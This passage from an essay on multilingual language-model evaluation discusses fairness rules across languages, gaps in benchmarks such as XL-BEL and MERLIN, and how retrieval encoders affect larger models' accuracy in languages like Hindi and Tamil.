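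The objection has less force against the worst-language rule, which allows a loss but never rewards one by itself. The translation pairs raised XLM-R's Thai score by ten points and lowered its Spanish score by five. The lowest score in any language rose from 16.7 to 21.1, so the change counts as an improvement under the worst-language rule. Weighted by number of speakers, however, the Spanish loss is almost four times the Thai gain. In this case nobody has to lose accuracy, because Spanish users can keep the copy trained without the translation pairs. Developers can look for such solutions before they trade one group's accuracy for another's.

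Others doubt that speakers need these tasks. Choudhury and Deshpande note that a predictive keyboard or speech recognition may be worth far more to some communities than the tasks in standard benchmarks. Few people ask for entity linking by name, but it supports question answering and other tools they might use. A lack of such tools isn't evidence that people don't want them. Blasi and colleagues found that the economic output of a language's speakers predicts the number of research papers on it better than the number of speakers does. A developer can learn what a community needs only by asking its members, and a large gap on a task the community doesn't need may not matter.

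The benchmarks also leave out most of the world's languages. The worst-served language in XL-BEL is Thai or Chinese, depending on the model, and both have tens of millions of speakers or more. Blasi and colleagues weight about 6,500 languages equally and count an untested language as zero, so a model that scored 100 percent in all ten XL-BEL languages would reach an $M_0$ of only 0.0015. Mbengue found that most written languages have no coverage in either Wikipedia or the large knowledge graphs, so nobody could build a test like XL-BEL for them.

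*LITMUS Predictor* (Srinivasan, Kholkar and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that estimates a model's performance in languages without labelled test data. These estimates can help researchers decide which languages to build tests for first, but they are least reliable for languages unlike any that have a test, which are often the ones in question. A claim about the "worst-served language" should therefore name the languages tested.

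Finally, many people now use large language models and never deal with an encoder directly, and the best of these systems have smaller gaps. On MERLIN, Pengpun and colleagues' best system scores only about five points higher in Indonesian than in Tamil. But a model from the same family with a quarter of the parameters and no search scores 74.7 percent in Indonesian and 50.4 percent in Tamil, so people who can only run a small model face a gap almost five times as large.

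Encoders also affect the answers people get from larger models, because many systems still use encoders to search for information. When Pengpun and colleagues gave CulturalPangea the five English Wikipedia entries that a multilingual encoder ranked closest, its score rose by half a point in Japanese but fell by 9 points in Hindi and 21 in Tamil.
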